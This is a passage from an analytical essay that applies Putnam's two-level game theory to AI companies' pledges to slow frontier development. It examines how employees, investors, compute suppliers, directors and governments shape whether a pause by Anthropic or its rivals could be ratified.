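The percentage of all employees who signed also gives equal weight to people with very different amounts of power. AI companies now employ many salespeople and recruiters, some of whom signed. thezvi thinks the best-known researchers signed at a much higher rate than the 4 per cent average across the three companies. If so, the signatories had more power to withhold something the companies needed than the same number of typical employees would have. The letter would also be a poor guide to what ordinary employees would accept.

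Employees who own shares have a financial reason to oppose a pause, though a weaker one if the pause applies to every company. An employee who cared only about her shares might therefore reject a pause by her own company and still sign a letter asking for the means to slow every company down. Readers of the letter couldn't tell her apart from a colleague who signed because he feared a catastrophe.

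People's sincerity is easier to believe when they have given something up. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest (become theirs to keep), and Coxon left after four. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. But this also makes him unlike colleagues who have worked there for years and have far more to lose if the share price falls.

### Leaving or staying

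In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, so the organisation loses the complaints that might have improved it. He also thought that complaints carry more weight when the people making them could leave. An employee worried about safety therefore has the most influence while she might resign but hasn't yet.

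OpenAI's staff successfully threatened to leave together in November 2023, when Microsoft offered to hire them all. Cautious researchers would find that threat harder to make, because they gain little by moving together to another company that is racing, and nonprofits could hire only a few of them. They might leave the field, but their employer could then replace many of them.

Which employees leave matters as much as how many. Suppose there are 100 members in Putnam's example, of whom 45 would accept only agreement A, 45 would accept only B, and ten would accept either. Either agreement could pass with 55 votes. If the ten flexible members resign, A and B each get 45 of the remaining 90 votes, and neither has a majority. If ten of those who would accept only A leave instead, B passes by 55 to 35 and A ties at 45 to 45.

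Resignations can also sort people between companies by how much they worry about safety. Anthropic began with seven people who left OpenAI. Several former employees quoted by Nolan said the seven left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. Jan Leike followed in 2024 after his dispute over computing power, and signed the 2026 letter as an Anthropic employee. This movement may be one reason the share of signatories was three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI, although Anthropic's early recruitment and Amodei's signature could also explain the difference.

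Such sorting can prevent a joint pledge even if nobody changes their opinion. Suppose two companies have 100 researchers each, a pause needs a majority at both, and 110 of the 200 researchers favour it. If each company has 55 supporters, both ratify. If 20 supporters at one company then swap jobs with 20 opponents at the other, the numbers become 35 and 75. The first company now refuses, so the joint pledge fails despite the larger majority at the second.

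Former employees may still help staff who remain at the companies. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, co-founded Guidelight, which supported the July letter, and Mishkin left OpenAI before she announced the coalition. Both could work with employees of several companies at once, which is difficult for someone whose employer sees the other companies as rivals. Putnam's basic model leaves out such direct ties between the two sides' constituencies, and he warned that this simplification becomes more misleading the more often the sides negotiate.

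Coxon also reached far more people by leaving than he could have in a company meeting. A single resignation removes one cautious employee out of more than 5,000, so it is worthwhile even if it persuades only a few others. The tenth or fiftieth resignation would probably attract less attention but remove just as much experience from the company. By then, the leader might be able to satisfy the remaining staff with a weaker pledge.

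Mishkin suggested that employees wondering whether to leave should also ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Part of that leverage comes from being able to see what their company does. The researchers who run Anthropic's experiments can check whether it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one, which Coxon can no longer do.

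## What investors and compute suppliers accept

Investors and compute suppliers usually accept or refuse a pledge without anybody asking for their approval. They do so by providing or withholding money and machines, whereas researchers do so through how they work.

When shareholders sell in protest at a pause, the company's valuation falls and it has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. Raising $50 billion takes about 2.5 per cent of a company worth $2 trillion, but about 5 per cent of one worth $1 trillion. Lenders can ask for higher interest. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi. Each extra percentage point of interest on $50 billion of new debt would cost $500 million a year. Suppliers can raise their prices when a contract comes up for renewal.

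These threats work only if the company needs something. Anthropic raised more than $120 billion by selling shares in its November initial public offering (IPO), Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom*. With that and the cash it already had, the company might not need to ask investors for money for several years, but it would still be bound by contracts it had already signed.

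### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

In September Reuters saw a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, and about 80 per cent of that could not be canceled or had to be paid regardless of use. That share is split among four partners: Broadcom ($161.2 billion), Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion) and Microsoft ($31.4 billion).

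The average cost of the $518 billion in contracts, about $52 billion a year, is a poor guide to what a pause would cost because the contracts begin at different times, last from about three to ten years and have different exit terms. Some of the deals had grown by the time Anthropic published its prospectus in October, so the table uses the later figures from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The yearly costs assume even payments, except for SpaceXAI, where they are based on the fee of about $3.1 billion a month that applies once it delivers all the agreed compute.

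| Supplier | Amount | Term | Cost a year | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased chips) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | $32 billion | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16 billion | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11 billion | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
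| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | $7 billion | If Microsoft seriously breaches the contract, or for capacity it does not deliver |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | $37 billion | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

The five contracts come to about $103 billion a year, twice the simple average. Without SpaceXAI, they come to about $66 billion a year, which Anthropic would owe even if it paused. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue would be about $67 billion a year.

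The payments will rise to that level gradually, as suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). A pause in the winter of 2026 would therefore leave far less capacity unused than a pause in 2028. Unless revenue keeps pace with the contracts, the later a pause comes, the harder investors will find it to accept.

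Outsiders cannot work out the exact payment schedule because Anthropic left the total for its computing commitments blank in the public prospectus. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that the company expects to spend part of the total by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Estimates of around $800 billion include further deals, but they combine minimum payments with sums that Anthropic may never owe.

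### What a pause does to the bill

A pause in training does not have to leave machines idle. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion, while training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion, or about two-thirds of the total. Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it has, so during a pause it could use some of the training chips to run Claude for them.

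Six weeks of training, research and internal use cost about $1.7 billion at the second-quarter rate, and pretraining one model would be only part of that. The delay that Amodei announced in November may therefore have wasted little capacity, and could have brought in extra revenue for a while.

A long pause would be more expensive. Customers would gradually move to rivals' newer models, and with no training run to use the spare chips, some would sit idle. Anthropic would still have to pay for them because it orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

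If Anthropic spends less with Amazon than the agreed minimum, it must pay the difference, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. The contract averages about $1.3 billion every six weeks. Anthropic could make up for six weeks of low use later if the minimum applies only to the ten-year total, but it might have to pay for capacity it never used if the minimum also applies to each year.

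Fixed payments for compute move the cost of a pause from suppliers to investors. In the worked example, investors gain 2d − 0.5d² from a joint pause of d months and accept up to four months, while the compute supplier gains 3d − 0.5d² and accepts up to six. If the company must pay the supplier for idle machines, at a cost to investors of 0.5 a month, the investors' limit falls to three months (4.5 − 4.5 = 0) and the supplier's rises to seven. The rival's side insists on at least three months, so the two sides can only agree on a pause of exactly three. If the payment is 1 a month, investors accept no more than two months and there is no deal. The supplier's willingness to accept a longer pause doesn't help, because the investors' limit was already the lower of the two.

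The right to cancel can restore some of that room, but only for a long pause. Cancelling takes 90 days' notice, so it would save nothing during a six-week delay. If Anthropic stopped training for a year after the initial periods had ended, and gave SpaceXAI notice on the first day, it would pay about $9 billion for the first three months and save about $28 billion over the other nine.

However, Anthropic might not get the chips back after a pause, and their owner, SpaceX, competes with it. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that either side could end the original agreement on 90 days' notice, and that it also used its computing capacity for its Grok models (quoted in Willison, 2026). The notice clause makes a long pause cheaper for Anthropic, but it also lets a rival take away capacity that Anthropic will need afterwards.

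### Partners with several roles

Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, customers, cloud providers, distributors and competitors, so their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. According to Mint, 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the three companies' cloud services.

The table lists the likely effects if Anthropic alone paused training. They are inferences from the partners' roles, and none of the three companies has published such a calculation.

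| Partner's role | A pause of a few weeks | A pause of a year |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Still receives the minimum payments | Still receives them, but may sell less above the minimum and win smaller contracts later |
| Investor | Little change, unless other shareholders expect more delays | Its shares probably lose value, unless the pause prevents an accident |
| Distributor | Goes on selling the existing models | Earns less from Claude, but can sell customers a newer model from somebody else |
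| Customer | Little change | Uses an ageing model or switches |
| Rival | Gains a few weeks | Gains customers and perhaps a technical lead |

A partner that is also a rival can want the opposite of what other shareholders want. Suppose a pause by Anthropic alone would lower the company's value by $35 billion. A partner with a 10 per cent stake would lose $3.5 billion. If the partner expected to gain $5 billion from customers who left Anthropic for its own models, it would welcome the pause. It would like a joint pause less, because it would have to stop too. Ordinary shareholders would prefer the joint pause because it protects Anthropic's position.

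Amazon's interests are especially mixed. Since 2023 it has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, and it can invest another $20 billion, though Anthropic caps its stake at 12 per cent. It has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, in instalments of $5 billion. According to Mint, the instalments depend on Anthropic meeting targets for computing capacity, but according to the newsletter analysis of Amazon's credit facility, they depend on Amazon's deliveries. A pause in training might delay the money if the targets measure how much capacity Anthropic takes up, but would not if they measure deliveries.

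Microsoft has a further reason to tolerate a pause by Anthropic alone, because it is a large shareholder in OpenAI. If Claude's customers moved to OpenAI, Microsoft could gain both as a shareholder and as a cloud provider.

Other suppliers are becoming investors too. AMD has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares while supplying chips expected to cost more than $20 billion. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reported preliminary talks about Nvidia investing up to $10 billion. A supplier that owns shares bears part of the cost of a pause even if its contract guarantees payment.

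That guarantee also has limits. Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) points out that suppliers still have to build or buy the capacity they have sold. Broadcom can demand its rent during a pause, but if the pause ruined Anthropic, Broadcom would be left with a legal claim and a large stock of chips, so a long enough pause would worry even the supplier with the strictest contract.

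### How customers reacted

Customers can refuse a pledge by taking their business elsewhere. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported unease among small companies that buy the two developers' models, although it was unclear how the pledges would affect the share sales. A start-up that has promised its own investors a product based on the next Claude model has reason to worry. Randall makes a similar point about financial advisers, many of whom have based business plans on steadily improving AI tools. Four subscribers also sued over the slowdown, though they are a very small share of the companies' users.

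A worried customer might sign a shorter contract or add a second model as a precaution without leaving, and either change would be easy to miss in one quarter's revenue. Anthropic could also replace some departing customers quickly while demand exceeded its capacity.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, which thezvi attributes partly to customers disliking some of its models when OpenAI had an impressive new one. If he is right, customers respond within months to a difference in quality between rival models. A long pause by one company would create such a difference and put its revenue growth at risk, unless every other company paused too.

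### The share sale as a test

Anthropic's listing looks like a good test of whether investors accept pacing, because the company asked them for money just after calling for a slowdown. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also done both in June.

Amodei's September essay appeared on a Saturday. The following Monday, AI-related shares fell around the world as investors worried that a slowdown would hurt companies across the industry. Anthropic's shares were not yet publicly traded, so the fall reflects investors' views of its suppliers and competitors.

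Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said investors in Anthropic and OpenAI would have reason to object only if the companies were genuine and stopped listing shares, stopped using more compute and stopped training models, and "that's not what they're saying". Anthropic had agreed to $517 billion of computing commitments in the eleven months to August, by one count that Randall cites. An investor who buys because he agrees with Luria expects no pause, or at least none that matters, so he has not accepted one and may object if Amodei proves him wrong.

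On 14 October Amodei and Krishna Rao, the finance chief, met investors in San Francisco. CNA's *Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reports that some attendees discussed valuing the company at around $1.5 trillion, down from the $2 trillion investors had expected. Quarterly revenue had risen 45 per cent to $16.8 billion, after more than doubling the quarter before. The sources attributed the lower valuation to this slower growth and to wider concern about how AI companies would pay for their data centres. Amodei's call for pacing in the September essay came only 18 days before the quarter ended, so it can have had little effect on that revenue and does not explain the lower valuation.

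The first two days of trading do not show that price either. On Thursday 19 November, the day Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety, the company's value reached $2 trillion and ended the day at $1.75 trillion. On Friday the shares fell 9 per cent, which would put the value at about $1.6 trillion. But the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.3 per cent that day, in a week when investors were also reacting to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

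Economists estimate the effect of an announcement by comparing a share's movement with what they would have expected from the rest of the market. Anthropic did 3.7 percentage points worse than the Nasdaq that Friday, but better than Nvidia, AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave, which all fell by more than 10 per cent. The result therefore depends on the comparison, and neither comparison separates the effect of Amodei's promise from that of everything else investors learned that week.

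His announcement on 30 November would be a somewhat better test, because the shares were trading by then. But the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so investors may have reacted before he spoke. An unexpected six-month pause would be a much better test.

OpenAI, by contrast, postponed its listing to at least 2027. In an interview published on the day of Amodei's essay, Altman said that a listing now would be "ill-advised". He may have expected to slow down and wanted to avoid taking on thousands of impatient shareholders first. But he might equally have been worried about the share price, so the remark is weak evidence that OpenAI was protecting its freedom to pause.

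The timing still affects who has to consent. Anthropic's new shareholders bought after hearing about pacing, and investors who opposed it could decline to buy. OpenAI's existing investors bought before Altman endorsed pacing. They also find it harder to sell their shares, which gives them more reason to complain to him directly.

### Investors who want more caution

Some investors wanted Anthropic to go more slowly. On 15 October Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, who oversees its public pension funds, asked Amodei to delay the listing until the company had addressed concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. According to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*, the funds had only about $7 million of their more than $325 billion at stake in Anthropic. The company listed its shares five weeks later.

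Levine could not easily refuse to buy. New York tracks the Russell 3000 share index for its own investments, so its funds would "automatically become long-term investors" once Anthropic joined the index, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*. Their purchase would not show whether they approve of Anthropic's plans. An index fund also cannot threaten to sell a company's shares while the company stays in the index.

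Such a fund also loses less from a pause than a shareholder who owns only Anthropic. It holds shares in Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so it recovers part of the loss when a customer leaves Claude for one of their models. But a serious AI accident could damage nearly everything it owns. If large index investors acted on this reasoning, they would tend to support a leader who wanted to slow down. However, they also own shares in chipmakers and would lose money if a pause reduced demand for chips.

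Even shareholders who care only about Anthropic have some reason to want caution. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports the company's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would wipe out a company worth $1.75 trillion. The expected loss is $17.5 billion, so a pause that halved the risk would be worth $8.75 billion to shareholders. These odds are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, so an optimistic shareholder can easily ignore the benefit and count only the lost sales.

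### What buyers accepted

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 in SpaceX's. But Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks. Someone who buys shares after reading hundreds of warnings has not necessarily thought about any particular one, let alone approved of it.

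Anthropic warned investors both that it might put its purpose before profit and that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place. These disclosures protect the company whether it goes too slowly or too fast. David Hsu of the Wharton School described the offer as asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

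According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus played down how much the company would give up for safety. In his reading, Anthropic was willing to accept embedded evaluators on its own, but would adopt its other pacing proposals only if they applied to the whole industry. He also reads the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic said it would lose to its rivals if it didn't do this. Five weeks later, Amodei proposed a law that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. An investor who had relied on thezvi's summary could say that this was not the company he had invested in. Anthropic could reply that a law would also bind its rivals, and that using AI to speed up research is different from leaving AI to do it alone.

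Analysts did tell investors to look for such conflicts. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advised them to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. Ordinary investors who didn't like the answer could choose not to buy shares, but those who bought would have no real say because of the founders' voting control.

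Investors who were warned of a possible pause, and paid less for their shares because of it, may still oppose the pause when it comes. Suppose a company would be worth $1,000 billion if it never paused and $800 billion if it paused for a year, and buyers think there is a 10 per cent chance of the pause. They should value it at $980 billion (0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 800), a $20 billion discount that compensates them for the risk. If the chief executive then announces the pause, their shares fall by about 18 per cent, and they would gain $200 billion by persuading him to cancel it. The discount they received earlier does not reduce that incentive.

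Disclosure therefore helps mostly by deterring the least patient investors and making lawsuits harder to win. A leader who needs shareholders' support during a long pause has to secure it again when the pause begins.

### Side payments

A side payment could help him do so. The most useful one for a supplier might be a longer contract. Suppose Anthropic owes a cloud provider $2 billion for capacity it will not use during a pause. The provider might agree to defer payment until 2034 in return for a promise of $3 billion in extra purchases that year. Investors would bear less of the cost during the pause, when it mattered most, but the company would have larger commitments to meet if it wanted to pause again.

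A company that needed an investor's help could offer it shares on favourable terms. Mint reports, for example, that Alphabet had an option to buy up to $10 billion of non-voting shares at the public offering price. If the shares rose 10 per cent afterwards, the option would be worth $1 billion. No report connects the option with pacing, so it does not count as a side payment for a pledge.

Some benefits could work against a pause. According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic has pledged at least 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund, and it matches the shares that employees pledge to charity. At a company valuation of $1.75 trillion, 5 per cent is worth about $88 billion. These pledges might make the public and staff more willing to trust the company, but they also give the charities a reason to want a high share price. Paying in cash, or making the payment depend on completing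 the pause, would avoid that problem.

As Putnam's example of the senators suggests, the company should compensate only those investors whose consent it lacks. Those investors are hard to identify when nobody votes, because every investor has a reason to sound reluctant. At least in a listed company, shareholders also learn what the others received and may ask for the same.

### What the directors may do

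Anthropic's directors would have to approve most such deals, and because the company is a public benefit corporation, they have more freedom to justify an expensive pause. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He says Musk's offer was so high that refusing it would have broken the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him unsuitable to run the company. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could have weighed the public's interest against the price.

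A pause is less clear-cut than a takeover. Directors of an ordinary company could also approve a pause if they argued that it would prevent lawsuits or protect the brand, since courts rarely second-guess such business decisions. But Anthropic's directors don't need to claim that a pause will pay for itself.

The directors are equally free to refuse, because the law does not fix how much weight they must give to the public's interest. Nor does it define how to measure the benefit, which the experts in La Nación's report think leaves Anthropic wide leeway. A director who believes that humanity is safer with Anthropic at the frontier could vote against a pause and cite the company's purpose. Anthropic told investors that it could not assure them it would achieve that purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

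There are few precedents among the public benefit corporations already on the stock market. They include the glasses seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, and all of them are much smaller than Anthropic. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly". A six-week delay probably didn't cost enough to test a company with more than $100 billion in cash. The directors would face a harder choice if revenue were falling, the payments to Broadcom and Google were due, and the safety staff wanted another six months.

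## Where the model falls short and what else could explain the events

The directors' choice would also depend on what Amodei wanted, but the leader in the worked example has no opinion about the pause and only looks for a length that the staff, the investors and the compute supplier will all accept. Putnam makes the same assumption for most of his article, but he admits that it is unrealistic and drops it near the end.

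### What the leader wants

Putnam gives three reasons why a leader might begin a negotiation that is demanding and risky for him. It may make him more popular at home. It may help him pass a policy he already favoured, as it did for Schmidt at Bonn. Italian conservatives likewise used pressure from the IMF in the 1970s to pass measures they could not have passed alone. Or he may believe the agreement is good for his country, which Putnam considers the best explanation of Carter's efforts over the Panama Canal. If these motives conflict, Putnam expects the leader to put his position at home first, because he can lose his job.

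Calling for a slower pace may help Amodei recruit, strengthen him against colleagues who want to go faster, or follow from what he believes about the danger. He is also a large shareholder, with about 245 million ordinary shares according to Financial Express, so a pause that cut Anthropic's value by $35 billion would cost him roughly $1 billion.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. Amodei claims that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it doesn't, or circumstances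 force its hand in ways that are not obvious.

An agreement needs the leader's signature, so the leader can veto it. In 1919 perhaps 80 per cent of the American public and the Senate would have accepted the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations, and Britain and France could have accepted those reservations. Wilson refused, telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing." In the worked example, the two companies can agree on a pause of three to four months. If one company's leader will not pause for more than two months, there is no deal, even though everyone he answers to would accept one.

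A leader may refuse an agreement because of the supporters he already has. Putnam describes a politician's coalition as a fixed investment, which the politician will not want to lose for one agreement. Similarly, a chief executive who has promoted people for building models quickly would have to find new allies before he could pause development, while one who recruited people by promising safety would not.

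Constituents can also want an agreement more than their leader does. If the other side knows he might lose his job by refusing, it can ask for more. A rival who favoured a long pause could therefore bargain harder with a chief executive whose researchers were already demanding one.

### Going round the people who must consent

In Roesch's revision of the theory, an agreement has to suit both the government and the domestic principal it answers to. If the government and foreign negotiators could agree on something the principal would refuse, he expects the government to try to bypass the principal. He describes involuntary defection as a failed attempt to do so.

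His account makes the leader look less innocent, because a leader who tries to get round his own side knows it might refuse, while one who misjudges it is surprised when it does. A chief executive could, for instance, announce a pause in an essay before the directors had discussed it, so that they could overrule him only by embarrassing the company. He could also describe a six-week delay as a change of schedule, which needs no board vote, and renew it every six weeks. If the directors stopped him in the fourth month, he could truthfully tell a rival that his board had blocked the pause, so the rival should also ask whether the board had ever approved it.

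### The ratification premium

In *The Ratification Premium*, a 2018 study of arms control treaties, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue that a dove could have opened relations with China, but "his ticket would have been more expensive". People often say that only a fierce anti-communist like Richard Nixon could have done it, because nobody suspected him of being soft. The premium is what a dove must offer, beyond what a hawk would, to get a treaty ratified.

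In their model, each politician weighs the cost of arming against the benefit of being strong relative to an adversary:

U = (1 − m) + g·m/(m + f)

Here m is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military, f is the adversary's share, and g is how much the politician values international strength compared with consumption at home. If f is 0.25, a politician with g = 1 prefers an m of 0.25, while a dove with g = 0.64 prefers 0.15. If the country now spends 0.25, the dove would like to cut spending even if the adversary did not cut its own.

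The president knows more than most senators about whether the adversary will keep its word. When a hawk signs a treaty, senators can infer that it is safe, because he would not have signed otherwise. They are suspicious when a dove signs, because he might have signed even if the treaty were unsafe. They must therefore reject some of a dove's good treaties to deter him from bringing them bad ones.

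The dovish president can solve this problem by winning over a hawkish senator who specialises in defence and knows whether the treaty is safe, offering a side payment that is usually more spending on weapons the treaty does not cover. The senator's endorsement is convincing even though everyone knows about the side payment, because the senator would have demanded much more to endorse a dangerous treaty.

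Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties. The Senate approved Nixon's missile treaty by 88 votes to 2 and George W. Bush's by 94 to 0. Carter nearly won support for his by offering more defence spending, but withdrew it after a series of crises made the Soviet Union look more dangerous. The Senate approved Obama's by 71 to 26 after he agreed to a major modernisation of American nuclear weapons. The treaties had different terms, so party and reputation may not explain the whole difference.

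The same problem can arise between a chief executive and his investors. In the worked example, investors gain 1.5 from a joint three-month pause if the rival keeps to it, but they lose 12 if the rival secretly keeps training (6 − 18). Suppose they think there is a 70 per cent chance that the rival is honest. If their leader dislikes pauses and would propose one only to an honest rival, they can infer from his proposal that the rival is honest, and they accept. If he is so worried about AI that he would propose one even to a dishonest rival, they expect to lose 2.55 (0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 12), so they refuse.

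He could offer them a side payment of 2.55. It would be cheaper to win over a director who knows whether the rival is honest and who values any pause at 2.5 less than they do. That director would endorse a pause with an honest rival for a payment of 1 (1.5 − 2.5 = −1), but would want 14.5 to endorse one with a cheat. Investors who saw the director accept 1 could conclude that the rival was honest.

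By this reasoning, Amodei would have to offer investors more than Zuckerberg would to get them to accept the same pause. He might do this by buying extra computing capacity, in which case the company would slow down less than its pledge suggested. But cautious researchers may want more proof from Zuckerberg than from Amodei, because they suspect that a leader known for speed will pause only in name.

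Embedded evaluators could act as endorsers, since they know more than investors do. But Karpf expects many of them to eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, where he has seen entry-level positions advertised at around $400,000. An evaluator who wanted such a job might endorse even a bad deal, and investors could then learn nothing from the endorsement.

### What is left to ratify when founders hold the votes

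At Anthropic, the founders control ordinary shareholder votes and the trust chooses most of the directors. The trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. She is Dario Amodei's sister and also chairs the board.

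Some of the people who would formally ratify a pledge therefore know the leader well and probably share many of his views. What they would accept may be close to what he already wants, and it is even closer at Meta, where Zuckerberg can replace the directors. The single-actor model explains decisions that need only a vote almost as well as Putnam's does.

Even someone who controls a majority of the votes cannot force researchers to stay or banks to lend. The two-level model should therefore explain more about a year-long pause, which needs researchers' and banks' continued cooperation, than about a delay of a few weeks.

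Founders who control the votes also lose a bargaining argument. Putnam observes that institutions that strengthen a leader at home may weaken him in negotiations abroad. Zuckerberg, for example, would struggle to convince a rival that his shareholders would block a pause.

### Objections to applying the theory to companies

A critic could say that the theory explains any outcome after the fact, because a pledge that survives is counted as inside the win-set and one that fails as outside it. Putnam makes the same complaint about scholars who explain foreign policy by a state's "strength" but measure that strength by the state's ability to overcome resistance. He also admits that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in the other countries. Snyder and Diesing found that governments in a crisis seldom tried to assess each other's internal politics and "did pretty miserably"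 when they did.

The best reply is to estimate the win-set before the outcome is known. Kreps and colleagues predict whether a president will need side payments from his known leanings, which are public long before the Senate votes. A researcher could similarly use AI companies' staff letters, contracts and job offers from rivals to forecast which pledges would fail, and publish the forecast in advance. Without such forecasts, the theory mostly explains these companies' decisions after the event, including why OpenAI's directors gave way in 2023.

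Companies also lack a fixed procedure for ratification. The Senate votes on a treaty on a known day and needs 67 votes if all members take part. If researchers start working slowly in the fourth month of a pause, nobody can say when they rejected the pause or how many of them it took.

Even in diplomacy, ratification is not always a single vote. Kreps and colleagues note that an international agreement that bypasses formal ratification may still need a majority in Congress to implement it. For a company, one can ask what a pledge requires and who must supply it. Anthropic's six-week delay required dozens of engineers to change teams, and outsiders could in principle check whether they did. This makes ratification observable, but it does not show how many refusals would have made the delay pointless.

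Another difficulty is that the same people appear on both sides of the negotiation. Employees of rival companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* together. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Nadella, whose company owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, backed Amodei's call for independent auditors. Musk agreed with Amodei too. He is Anthropic's rival at Level I but also its supplier at Level II, since Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres, as International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* points out.

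Putnam knew of similar cases, such as talks over mining rights in which both governments might privately consult the same multinational company. The model can keep its two levels if they are treated as roles, so that Musk can refuse to slow down as a rival and end a contract as a supplier. But it must then allow for correlated opinions. Suppose the staff of each of three companies are 70 per cent likely to accept a pause. The chance that all three accept is only 34 per cent (0.7³) if they decide independently, but 70 per cent if they follow the same debate and always reach the same conclusion. Treating the companies as independent would then make a joint pledge look much harder to ratify than it is.

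Governments add a third level because they also have to satisfy people at home. Amodei's plan ends with coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that Trump rejected the slowdown and that Xi Jinping, China's leader, called it a "Cold War playbook". Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios story, quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissing Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture". Even a president who wanted a law would need Congress, which had passed none eleven weeks after the essay. A treaty would also have to pass the Senate, which in 1999 rejected a ban on nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, with only 7 per cent of voting Republicans in favour.

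The theory can include a third level, since it already covers the several stages of European farm policy. The ratification premium even suggests a prediction that a president known for opposing limits on AI, such as Trump, could get a treaty on pacing through the Senate more easily than a president who had always wanted one. But every added level brings another win-set that nobody has measured, which makes it even easier to explain any outcome afterwards.

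### Comparing the predictions

The single-actor and two-level models explain changes to pledges differently. A third possible explanation is an event that alarms every company at once, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

| | Single actor | Two-level game | Common shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes a pledge | A rival's move, or a change in the company's lead | A change in who has power inside the company, or in what they want | An event that alarms everyone |
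| Which companies change | Those whose competitive position has changed | Those where the internal change took place | All of them, at about the same time |
| Evidence against it | A pledge changes while rivals and the lead stay the same | A pledge stays the same after a large internal change | Companies that faced the same event react differently |

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its unconditional commitment to pause with promises that depend on its lead and on its competitors' safeguards. These are the factors that matter in the single-actor model. Karnofsky's argument that rivals would not have followed a pause also fits that model.

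The timing fits less well, because rivals were no more certain to follow in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitment, than in 2026. By then, Anthropic expected keeping it to be a greater burden, since it would soon need security that it did not think it could build in time. A company acting as a single decision-maker would respond to such a burden even if no rival had moved.

A two-level explanation would need a change inside Anthropic shortly before February, such as a new investor with demands or the departure of someone who had defended the commitment. The company had hired many people from outside the AI safety community, but this gradual hiring does not explain why the policy changed in February rather than the previous autumn. The single-actor model therefore explains this case better, unless evidence appears that someone inside the company had refused a long pause.

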